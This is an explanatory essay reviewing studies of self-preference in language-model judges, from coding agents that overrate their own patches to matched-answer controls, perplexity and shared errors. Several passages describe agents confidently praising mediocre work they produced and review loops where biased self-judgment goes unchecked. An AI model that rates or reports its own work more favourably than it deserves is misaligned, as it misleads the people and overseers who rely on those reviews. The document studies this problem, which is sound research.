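# Ownership biases and whether AI systems overrate their own proposals

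## What it means for a model to judge its own work

Self-critique is a model's assessment of its own output, which can take the form of a score, a list of faults, a ranking or a decision to revise. Companies now use it to check code, choose between proposals and improve drafts. People are rather bad at judging their own work. Psychologists think this is partly because people tend to value things more if they own them, worked on them or thought of them first. It is less clear whether these findings apply to language models.

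*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of a software engineer who wants a coding agent to repair a faulty authentication service. A coding agent is a language model with the tools to read files, run commands and edit code on its own. She first asks a second agent, running on the same model, how likely the repair is to succeed, and it estimates a 72% chance. Midway through the work, the estimate rises to 78%. When the patch (the proposed change to the code) is ready, a review agent rates it correct and complete, with a 92% chance of success. Another reviewer, instructed to look for bugs, finds only minor concerns and gives it 85%, but the patch fails. The same overconfidence appeared across 100 programming tasks, where one of the models gave its finished patches an average 73% chance of success and only 35% of them worked.

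The set-up doesn't quite support the obvious reading that the model went easy on its own work. The review agent received a task description and a finished patch from another agent, rather than looking back over its own conversation. Kaddour and colleagues also found judges too optimistic about a different model's patches. Perhaps the reviewer could not tell a good patch from a bad one, whoever wrote it, a problem called evaluator uncertainty. When Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, hid the author's identity from ten newer models, the models correctly judged whether a piece of code was correct only 53% of the time. But uncertainty alone can't fully explain the results, since it would produce mistakes in both directions, and the mistakes of Kaddour and colleagues' agents leaned heavily towards approval. A general tendency towards optimism would explain that lean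 without any reference to authorship.

A model overrates its output when it judges that output better than it is. This can be measured against the truth or against how the same judge treats equally good work by others. The engineer's patch is a clear case by the first measure, but the second requires comparing the reviewer's judgment of it with its judgment of an equally bad patch from elsewhere. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output over that of others, differs from overrating because a model that writes better patches than its rivals ought to prefer its own.

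### What the model has in front of it

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its output depends on what it learned in training and on its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment, including instructions, files and the conversation so far. In *Harness engineering*, Ryan Lopopolo (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, writes that for a coding agent, anything outside the context "effectively doesn't exist". His example is a decision that a team made in a chat thread and never recorded in the project's files, but the point applies equally to the agent's own past work when that work is outside the context.

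Chat software splits the context into user turns, which hold what a person or another program sent, and assistant turns, which hold the model's replies. The model reads its earlier replies as text and has no separate record of writing them. Little besides the turn label and the writing style identifies the author.

Experimenters can change who seems to have written something without changing the text itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code patches in several layouts. In some, the model wrote a patch and rated it within a single reply. In others, the patch appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked how correct it was. Both layouts are forms of own-turn presentation, in which the arrangement of the conversation implies, without stating, that the model is the author. For comparison, Khullar and colleagues opened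 a new conversation in which the user's message presented the patch as a proposed solution, without saying who wrote it. This is a fresh context, in which the judge sees the work but not the exchange that produced it. An authorship label identifies the author more directly, with a few words in the prompt such as "you wrote this" or "another model wrote this".

Work is on-policy when the judging model generated it and off-policy when it came from somewhere else, such as a person or a competing model. Its label or its place in the conversation can misrepresent its origin. An experimenter can put someone else's patch in an assistant turn, which programmers call prefilling, or show a model its own patch with no name attached. Origin and presentation can be varied independently, and much of the confusion about whether models favour themselves comes from changing both at once.

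A context can also be fresh to varying degrees. An engineering post from Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes two ways of handling a conversation that has grown too long. Compaction summarises the earlier part in place, and the same agent continues with the shortened history. A context reset clears everything and starts a new agent with a written handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps. The new agent never sees the old conversation, but the handoff may well include the builder's opinion of the work along with the facts.

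A model acts as a judge when it scores or compares outputs. In scoring, it sees one piece of work and gives it a number. In pairwise comparison, it sees two and picks the better one. Pairwise comparison cancels out general leniency, because a judge that rates everything highly must still choose, but it doesn't show how much better the judge rates its choice. For this reason, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models for numerical predictions.

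### Critique, ranking and revision

"Judging its own work" covers at least three tasks, and a model that does one well may not do the others well.

Critique means finding the faults in a piece of work, or deciding that it has none. Its largest use is code review. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, and someone else reads the change before it is merged. In February, GitHub (2026) announced that its Copilot coding agent now runs its changes through Copilot's own reviewer before it opens a pull request, then improves the patch in response. In one session, the agent caught an over-complicated line it had written and simplified it. By August, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic review to pull requests from bots, including its own cloud agent. On December 1, Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, reported a new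 tier in which eight review agents examine one change and pool their findings. GitHub counts more than 60 million Copilot reviews, and an agent takes part in more than one in five code reviews on the site.

Lopopolo's group at OpenAI built a product of about a million lines without writing any code by hand. Codex, its coding agent, reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents, responds to their comments and repeats the cycle until every agent reviewer approves. People may review the result but don't have to. If all those reviewers are biased toward Codex's work, the review loop itself won't expose the bias, though running the software might.

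"Self-review" in a product announcement is a looser term than self-critique in the strict sense. GitHub lets customers choose which model writes the code, so the writer and the reviewer may be different models under one brand name. Conversely, two agents with different names and instructions may run on the same model, as in the engineer's case above.

A model needs to rank proposals when it can test only a few of them. Bansal and colleagues study agents that do machine-learning research. Such an agent can suggest ideas for improving a system with little effort, but testing each idea requires a slow training run. In their study, three models wrote 288 ideas in total, and those three models and two others predicted how much each idea would change the result. An experiment reveals when a model has ranked an idea too high, but an idea ranked too low is never tested, so that mistake stays hidden.

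Revising a draft means deciding whether it is good enough and, if not, what to change. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents a commercial version of this process. The customer writes a rubric, which lists criteria for the finished work. An agent produces a draft, a grader checks it against each criterion, and the agent tries again, for three rounds by default and twenty at most. The grader works in a separate context so that the agent's choices do not influence it. One customer in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) uses the loop for prose. Subagents write drafts, the grader scores them against the publisher's editorial principles and the user's voice, and only drafts that score high enough reach the user.

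The separate grader addresses a problem that the developer Prithvi Rajasekaran describes in Anthropic's engineering post. When agents were asked about work they had produced, they praised it confidently, even where a human observer would find it plainly mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. This is an engineer's observation rather than a controlled experiment, and ownership may not fully explain it, since a separate evaluator was also inclined to be generous. In early trials, it found real defects, then reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work. Spotting a fault and giving it proper weight are evidently different skills, and a judge can fail at the second even when it did not produce the work.

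A fourth use matters more in the long run because the model's judgments change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model to raise the rewards its outputs receive. Usually people, tests or a different model supply those rewards. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a translation system, SSR-Zero, in which one model alternates between producing translations and judging them, and its judgments serve as the rewards. If those judgments were biased, training would push the model towards whatever it already overrates.

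That danger is real but not inevitable. *StraTA* (2026) trains agents partly on their own judgments about which of their steps went wrong. Over the first 50 training steps, the accuracy of those judgments rose from 72.6% to 90.1%. Accuracy here means agreement with another model, which is a weaker standard than the truth, and the self-generated reward had little weight compared with the reward for completing the task. Still, a model can apparently get better at spotting its own mistakes while it trains on those judgments.

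### Three human biases and a puzzle

Ownership bias here covers three findings about people. The endowment effect is the tendency to demand more to give up something one owns than one would pay to get it. Effort justification is the tendency to value a result more because one worked or suffered for it. Psychologists call this the IKEA effect when people built the result themselves. Not-invented-here bias is the tendency to undervalue ideas because they come from outside oneself or one's group.

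On the face of it none of this should carry over. A language model owns nothing, so it has nothing to lose in a sale. It does not tire, and a thousand lines of code cost it no evenings. It may have no memory of writing the text at all: Cuadron and Gupta's agents received each of twenty successive requests in a new conversation, with no recollection of the earlier ones, and built on code they had written as they might on anyone's. (Some products now store notes between sessions, so amnesia is a common condition and not a universal one.)

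Yet there are two reasons to expect some resemblance between models and people. Models learned from human writing, which is full of authors defending their books and engineers defending their designs, and they may have learned to imitate that attitude. Developers also train models to be consistent, because someone who asks an assistant for advice does not want it to take the opposite view a minute later. Khullar and colleagues suggest that this consistency, though useful in conversation, can distort a model's evaluations.

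Even if a person and a model favoured their own work to exactly the same degree, the causes could differ. Both might give their own essay an extra point, the person out of attachment and the model because the phrasing is the kind it tends to produce. The cause affects which remedies work. Setting a manuscript aside for a month may help a writer whose attachment fades, but a delay would not weaken a model's preference for its own phrasing.

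### Six candidate causes

Familiar style is the least psychological explanation for why a model might overrate its own work. A model mostly writes text to which it assigns high probability, and it may favor such text when judging. It may also miss an error because of the same weakness that caused it. If so, the model should still overrate its work in a fresh context with no label identifying the author, and should also overrate the work of closely related models.

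An ownership bias in the narrow sense would lead a model to overrate work simply because it believes the work is its own. If a model has this bias, falsely labeling someone else's essay as its own should be enough to raise the model's rating of it.

Commitment requires more than a label, because the model must already have given an answer that it then defends. The closest human parallel is choice-supportive bias, in which people view an option more favourably because they chose it. Commitment is easy to confuse with the work's position in the conversation, because a model's own answer normally appears in an assistant turn. Prefilling can separate the two by placing another model's patch in an assistant turn. If position alone causes leniency, the model should judge that patch as leniently as one it wrote.

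If effort affects how a model rates its own work, its ratings should rise with the amount of work it has done, when quality is equal. It is debatable what "effort" means for a system that does not tire. A long record of attempts and corrections might raise a score because it looks like evidence of care, which in many cases would be a reasonable inference and not a bias.

A model that distrusts outside ideas might rate its own proposal fairly but underrate everyone else's. A pairwise comparison can't distinguish this from overrating its own proposal, because that proposal wins either way. A test therefore needs to score each proposal separately and compare the scores with an independent measure of quality.

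Several of these causes could act together, and all of them have more influence when the evaluator is uncertain. A judge that can see that a patch is broken has a reason to reject it regardless of its label, but when the judge can't tell, a slight bias from style or position may be enough to decide the verdict.

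## Telling overrating apart from a deserved preference

Suppose a model and a rival answer the same hundred questions, and the model then picks the better answer to each. If it picks its own 80 times, that alone is little evidence that it overrates its answers. If its answers were better on exactly those 80 questions, it judged perfectly. If they were better on only 50, it picked its own too often, but the cause may be uncertainty about which answers were better rather than favouritism.

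Early work did not separate these possibilities. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which did much to establish the use of models as judges, Zheng and colleagues compared how often answers won under model and human judges. They took a model's higher marks for its own answers as evidence of self-favouring. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues object in *Play Favorites* (2025) that Zheng's team never specified how the two sets of verdicts should relate. A model judge can differ from people in ways unrelated to authorship, such as preferring longer answers. If the model also writes long answers, that preference will look like self-favouring.

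### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer a tidy way to do the accounting. A judge compares its own answer to a question with a reference answer from another model. Instead of a bare verdict, they record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer, and they average it over both orders of presentation, since many judges lean towards whichever answer comes first. The mean over all questions is the self-preference rate. An outside standard, which they call an oracle, settles which answer really is better. For maths and multiple-choice questions the oracle is an answer key, for code it is a set of tests, and for open-ended requests it is a panel of other models. The true win rate is the share of questions on which the oracle sides with the judge's answer. Then:

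bias = self-preference rate − true win rate

By this formula, a model that votes for itself 80% of the time and deserves to win 80% of the time has no bias. But two opposite errors can also add up to zero, so it helps to separate the questions the judge deserved to win from those it deserved to lose:

bias = unearned credit − unrecognised merit

unearned credit = (1 − true win rate) × self-vote when it deserves to lose

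unrecognised merit = true win rate × (1 − self-vote when it deserves to win)

Suppose a judge has a true win rate of 0.70, and gives itself 0.95 of the vote when it deserves to win and 0.40 when it deserves to lose. Its self-preference rate is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.785, so its bias is 0.785 − 0.70 = 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points. Subtracting unrecognised merit (0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035) from unearned credit (0.30 × 0.40 = 0.120) gives the same result.

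The judge votes for its own worse answer 40% of the time, but this is overrating only to the extent that it votes for other models' worse answers less often. Suppose it sees other models' answers to the same questions, all of which also deserved to lose, and votes for those 36% of the time. Then only 4 of the 40 points are due to the answer being its own, and the other 36 are evaluator uncertainty. Over all the questions, the effect of the answer being its own is 0.30 × 0.04, or just over one vote in a hundred.

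A judge that picks winners by flipping a coin has no preference for its own answers, but the formula can still assign it a bias. If its true win rate is 0.20, the formula gives a bias of +0.30, and if its true win rate is 0.70, a bias of −0.20. For this judge, the measured bias depends only on how good its own answers are. Looking only at the questions the judge deserved to lose makes the problem worse, because every random mistake there counts as a vote for itself. The coin-flipping judge would vote for itself on half of those questions, which looks like serious favouritism.

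"Uncertainty" is a slightly misleading name, since a judge can be confident and still unable to tell good from bad. A model that gets a maths problem wrong because it misunderstands a theorem may endorse its own answer without hesitation, but it would probably also endorse anyone else's answer that made the same mistake.

### Matching bad answers with bad answers

Roytburg and colleagues measured the figure assumed above to be 36. They started with the questions on which the judge's answer lost to the reference answer. For each question, they found answers from other models that had lost to the same reference, and had the judge compare each of these substitutes with the reference, using the same prompt. They then subtracted the judge's vote for the substitute, averaged if there were several, from its vote for its own answer. If the judge doesn't favor its own work, these differences should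 average zero or less across the questions. They used a paired t-test to check whether the average was higher than chance would explain.

They applied this control to four earlier experiments, covering nine datasets and 16 models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the verdicts of outside models as a stand-in for true quality on tasks such as translation. The other two experiments dealt with news summaries and reading comprehension.

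Across 37,448 comparisons, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. Half of the results lost statistical significance. The difference was zero or negative in roughly 40% of the combinations of model and dataset.

The models differed a good deal, though. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the average reduction was 98.8%, which Roytburg and colleagues describe as a near-total collapse, yet Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own losing answers by 20 points. The average can be this high because a model whose bias drops below zero counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets a model that keeps a sizeable bias.

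The most informative results come from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests. Six Qwen2.5 models of increasing size each judged its own answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B). The middle column follows from the other two by subtraction.

| Judge | Vote for its own losing answers | Vote for others' losing answers | Excess for its own |
|---|---|---|---|
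| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | +3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 points |

The smallest of the six models chooses almost exactly at random. By the uncorrected figure, it is the most self-favouring and the largest model is the least, but the corrected figure nearly reverses that order. Larger models are much better at rejecting bad answers in general, but the improvement is smaller for their own bad answers.

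Elsewhere, Qwen2.5-72B kept an excess of 19 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, and 10 points on coding problems. Qwen2.5-32B kept 12 points on maths and 17 on MMLU, but almost nothing on code. Models from other families also kept an excess, with 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU and 23 for Google's Gemma 2 9B on AlpacaEval. Some of the figures are unreliable because strong models make few mistakes on these tests. Qwen2.5-72B had only 20 losing answers on MATH500 and 50 on MMLU. The AlpacaEval figure for Qwen2.5-32B is more reliable because it is based on 873 losing answers.

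GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which judged summaries of news articles, were at the other extreme. They gave their own losing summaries about half the vote, as random choice would, but gave other models' losing summaries considerably more. Taken literally, the corrected differences of −18 to −23 points mean that these models judged their own summaries more harshly than other models'.

I doubt that reading, because of how the matching works.

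A losing summary is one that the oracle ranked below the reference, whether by a little or a lot. The substitutes for GPT-4 came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose losing summaries may well have been better than GPT-4's.

The same weakness could produce the trend in the table. A large model's losing answers are probably near misses, while some of its substitutes come from weaker models that lost by a wide margin. A fair judge would then prefer its own answers. Roytburg and colleagues reply that judges and their substitutes had similar win rates overall, with a correlation of 0.85. They also repeated the maths, factual and coding tests using only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. The average excess fell from about 13 points to 8 for Qwen2.5-72B, and from about 12 to 4 for Qwen2.5-32B. The standard error for the smaller model was nearly 4 points,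 so its remaining excess could be zero. They did not report this check for AlpacaEval.

Their weaker argument uses Shannon entropy to measure how evenly the judge's vote was split. The vote was about as evenly split over the judge's own losing answers as over the substitutes, and they take this as a sign that favouritism does not drive the uncertainty. But a 40% vote and a 60% vote have the same entropy, so a judge could favour its own answers without changing this measure.

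On open-ended tasks, the oracle is another source of doubt because its labels come from other models. Those labels agreed only moderately well (a kappa of 0.60 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the models may share preferences that have little to do with quality. Most of the judges also date from 2024 or earlier. Today's models are far more capable, so if the excess grows with ability, the old figures may understate it.

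### When a strong model is wrong

Chen, Wei and colleagues had already addressed the simplest objection, that a good model ought to prefer itself. They had eleven models judge their own answers against those of the same seven opponents, with ties allowed, and used only questions with checkable answers. Self-preference tracked quality closely. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 80% of comparisons with the small Mistral 7B, but in only 4% of comparisons with GPT-4o. Most of the strong models' self-preference was legitimate because their answers were objectively better.

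They call a judge's preference for its own answer "harmful" only when that answer is wrong and the opponent's is right. The strong models did badly in such cases. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, compared with 57% and 54% for Qwen2.5-3B. The larger model's verdicts on MATH500 were still right 92% of the time overall, which was possible because it seldom gave a wrong answer when an opponent gave a right one.

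Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that stronger models have more trouble recognising when they are wrong. They may be right, but this doesn't yet show favouritism, because the questions a strong model gets wrong are likely to be hard or deceptive, and it might accept anyone's wrong answer to them. The 86% is also an average over seven opponents, five of which gave exactly 100%, probably from a handful of questions each. When Roytburg and colleagues averaged the vote over questions instead, they got 54%, and 34 of those points also went to other models' wrong answers.

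Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges made fewer harmful choices when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. On MATH500, the rate fell from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 71% to 56% for Qwen2.5-32B, while a related model trained for long reasoning had a rate of 35%. The benefit is much less clear with the matched control. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 19 points on MATH500, about twice its excess without reasoning, though its excess on MMLU disappeared. Reasoning may help a judge find the right answer without reliably making it more even-handed about wrong ones.

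### Separating the judge from the author

Votes for or against an answer suit tasks with an answer key. For graded scores, Spiliopoulou and colleagues use a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. In words, their equation is:

judge's score = judge's usual level + sensitivity × human score + self-bias + family bias + adjustment for the criterion + error

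The self-bias term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family term only when a related model did. In the paper's illustration, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a self-bias of 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to the one from another model and 0.65 to its own. If a judge is generous to all answers, that counts toward its usual level rather than its self-bias.

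In one study, nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people scored each of the 5,364 answers on criteria such as helpfulness and correctness. The nine models then scored the answers too. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own, mostly by scoring itself too low on faithfulness to the source. The biases were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most averages fell between 0.90 and 1.0. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only 0.02 apart, so a bias of that size could decide which came first.

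The equation accounts for the author's ability only through the human scores, which were noisy. The raters' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.28 out of 1, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. If people miss some of what makes GPT-4o's answers good, and GPT-4o detects it, the regression will count a deserved preference as self-bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They got much the same pattern when they replaced the human scores with scores from unrelated models, which is reassuring, though models may share preferences that people lack. It is also hard to explain by noise why GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was far from the best writer of the nine, overrated itself too.

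Differences in how well models write can greatly distort measures of their bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers in 9,312 comparisons. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures preference for models in the same family. The obvious method is to check whether a Qwen judge votes for Qwen answers more than for other answers. By that method, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 points and the judge from Yi, a weaker family, had none. But across the four families, this measure had a 0.95 correlation with the ability of the models that wrote the answers, so it mostly reflected how well each family wrote.

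Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges voted on the same model's answers. Qwen answers got 62.0% of the vote from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. Yi answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. The bias was 7.6 points in both cases, but Yi's had been hidden because even the Yi judge gave Yi answers slightly less than half the vote. Judges from all four model families favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

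Their data also suggest a test for unreliable judges. When they swapped the order of two answers, 55.4% of the verdicts changed. If a judge has a slight preference and picks its favourite with probability *p* each time, it will contradict itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. Gemma 2 contradicted itself on 78.8% of pairs, so it was following position rather than merely guessing. Choosing the first answer about 88% of the time would produce that rate. Averaging over both orders turns such verdicts into ties, which removes the position effect but also removes any sign of favouritism on those pairs.

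### Newer models

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models, including several from late 2025. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer out of ten and kept pairs of answers whose scores differed by at most a quarter of a point. They then counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that did not include its own work.

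Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed almost no difference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. In contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured itself in the regression study, but the two studies' methods differ too much to show that Claude models have changed.

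Yang and colleagues' baseline can't really remove general preferences for a style, though they intend it to. A judge that prefers a certain kind of prose and also writes it will still appear to favour itself. Every pair of other models' answers can enter the baseline with either answer as the target, so the baseline comes out at about half the rate at which the judge keeps its verdict when the order changes. It therefore corrects for indecision, which matters because Llama 3.2 3B scored almost exactly zero only by nearly always changing its verdict.

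Style is a plausible explanation for any excess preference, because none of these experimenters told the judge who wrote each answer or placed an answer in the judge's own earlier turn, so the excess had to come from the text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of generated prose, which left little style to recognise. In blind judging, the self-preference disappeared once they controlled for quality and the judge's severity, leaving a small bias against the judge's own selections. Labels naming a selection as the judge's own still raised its score.

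## Familiar style and shared errors

A model judging its own text could favour it without treating it as its own. It may rate predictable text higher, and few texts are as predictable to a model as the ones it wrote. Or it may miss an error because it still lacks the knowledge it needed to avoid making it. These two explanations are the main alternatives to an ownership bias.

### A taste for predictable text

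A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers can feed it a finished text and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity sums up these probabilities in one number:

perplexity = (1 / product of the *n* token probabilities)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model assigns the three tokens of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. If each token had a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2. A model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model because it mostly picked likely tokens when writing it.

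Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether this explains self-preference. They used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers, and had eight models judge the same kind of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred its opponent's. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight models.

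They then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six models they could test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For those four, the pattern was much the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. If authorship mattered in itself, a judge should have favoured its own answer over an equally predictable one from another source.

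The study had no perplexity figures for GPT-4, the model with the most bias. One of the four models, oasst-pythia-12b, underrated its own answers even though it favored predictable text, so that preference can't be the only factor.

One of their examples suggests another factor. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that, as a language model, it couldn't see physical objects, and then gave a list. GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. A model that has learned to add caveats may also have learned to reward them, in which case it favors its own answer because it writes and judges by the same standard, rather than because it likes particular words.

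Something similar may have happened in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), which compared feedback from OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants on beginners' programming answers. Three researchers scored the feedback without knowing who wrote it. When o1 scored the feedback, it gave its own higher marks than the researchers did and the teaching assistants' lower marks. The instructions for writing the feedback closely matched the scoring criteria, so o1 could have applied the same interpretation of those criteria when writing its feedback and when scoring it.

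Newer measurements suggest that predictability plays a limited role. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, answers from the judge's model family had a typical perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for other families' answers. When they included this difference in their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. Predictability may not be the cause, since clear writing could be both easier to predict and better. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that when the two answers were in different languages, the correlation between perplexity and a judge's preferences was only −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation.

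Changing the text is a more direct test than measuring it. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the judge's answers and its competitor's in the same style. They measured bias as the judge's vote for its own answers minus the vote a panel of other models gave those answers. When Llama 3.1 8B judged its answers against the 70B version's, rewriting both in an "attractive" style cut its bias from 18.7 points to 7.2. The 70B model's bias fell from 3.3 points to 1.4.

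Part of that drop may be due to answer quality rather than style. The 8B model's answers probably lost most comparisons, which would make an indecisive judge look biased, as with the coin-flipping judge. If the rewriting brought the two sets of answers closer in quality, the measured bias would have shrunk even if the judge's tastes had no effect.

Chen and colleagues also trained two models from different developers on the same collection of conversations. Their biases were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' own chat versions. Similar training probably made the models both write and judge more alike, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

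### Errors that the judge shares

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, studied models that can read images as well as text. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned a photograph of some wood as beehives with a beekeeper, though there was no beekeeper in it. Most judges gave the caption less than their usual score. Gemini gave it 1 out of 1, well above its average of 0.76 for its own captions. Gemini may have favored its own phrasing, or it may have mistaken the wood for beehives again when it judged the caption.

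Code offers a better test because running it shows whether a judge is right. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models write programs and then judge whether each program would pass each hidden test. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own programs on 38% of the tests they failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for programs from other developers' models. Overall, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct.

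Some of this gap arises because better models make errors that are harder for judges to spot, as Pombal and colleagues found. But when the researchers grouped the programs by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5 was still roughly 7 to 15 times as likely to miss its own failures in four of the five groups with data. Even on tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was about five times as likely to pass its own program.

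Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, however. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing its program, it may misread the problem in the same way when judging, so its own program looks right. Claude's program may contain a different misreading, which GPT-5 can detect. GPT-5 would then show a large self-preference even if authorship had no effect on its judgments.

The same reasoning applies to multiple-choice questions. A judge's own wrong answer is usually the option it believes is correct, while another model may have chosen an option that the judge knows is wrong. The matched-answer control doesn't remove this difference, because the answers it matches all lost but may contain different mistakes. A better control would use another model's answer with the same mistake. If the judge accepted that answer as readily as its own, ownership wouldn't explain any of its preference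 for its own answers.

Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors grew more similar as models became more capable, and harder questions did not seem to be the main reason.

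A second opinion from a related model may therefore add little. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a Qwen judge got 66.5% of factual questions right when they came with misleading appeals to authority. Adding a checker from the Qwen family raised this to 74%, but GPT-4o was a better checker on three of the four kinds of misleading cue tested. If nearly all models make the same mistake, though, a judge will miss it in every model's work, which is general leniency rather than self-preference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern, in which language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of automated judge.

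### Does recognition cause preference?

For several years, the best-known evidence for something closer to ownership came from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written.

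GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from those written by people, but not from those of other models. Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. After this further training on examples from 500 articles, both were right more than 90% of the time. The better a model was at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

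This could have happened because a model was claiming the better summary as its own, so Panickssery and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had improved the summaries. It had not, and judges slightly preferred the original models' work. The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary, choosing the one with more vowels or always answering "1". These models showed the same linear relationship, which the researchers took as a sign that fine-tuning itself had not created the link.

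That check is weaker than it looks. Both scores come from a choice between "1" and "2" about the same two summaries, so any training that changes how a model makes such choices could move both scores together. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2's confidence that it had written a summary already rose and fell with its confidence that the summary was better, with a rank correlation of 0.73 on one set of articles. But it could not tell its own summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so successful recognition probably wasn't what linked its two answers.

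Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that they had not proved the causal claim and had no independent ratings of the summaries' quality. They showed that when two models judged the same pairs, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries added up to more than 100%. Differences in quality alone can't explain that total, but a preference for familiar text would produce it as easily as self-recognition would.

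Later tests for self-recognition had mixed results. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models did little better than chance at naming which of them had written a text, and most of them rarely claimed to have written anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to find their own answer picked the one they judged best, so their claims of authorship followed from their preferences.

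A model may also contain information about authorship that doesn't appear in its answers. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate a model's own summaries from human ones using the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. But telling a machine's writing from a person's is much easier than telling one model's writing from another's.

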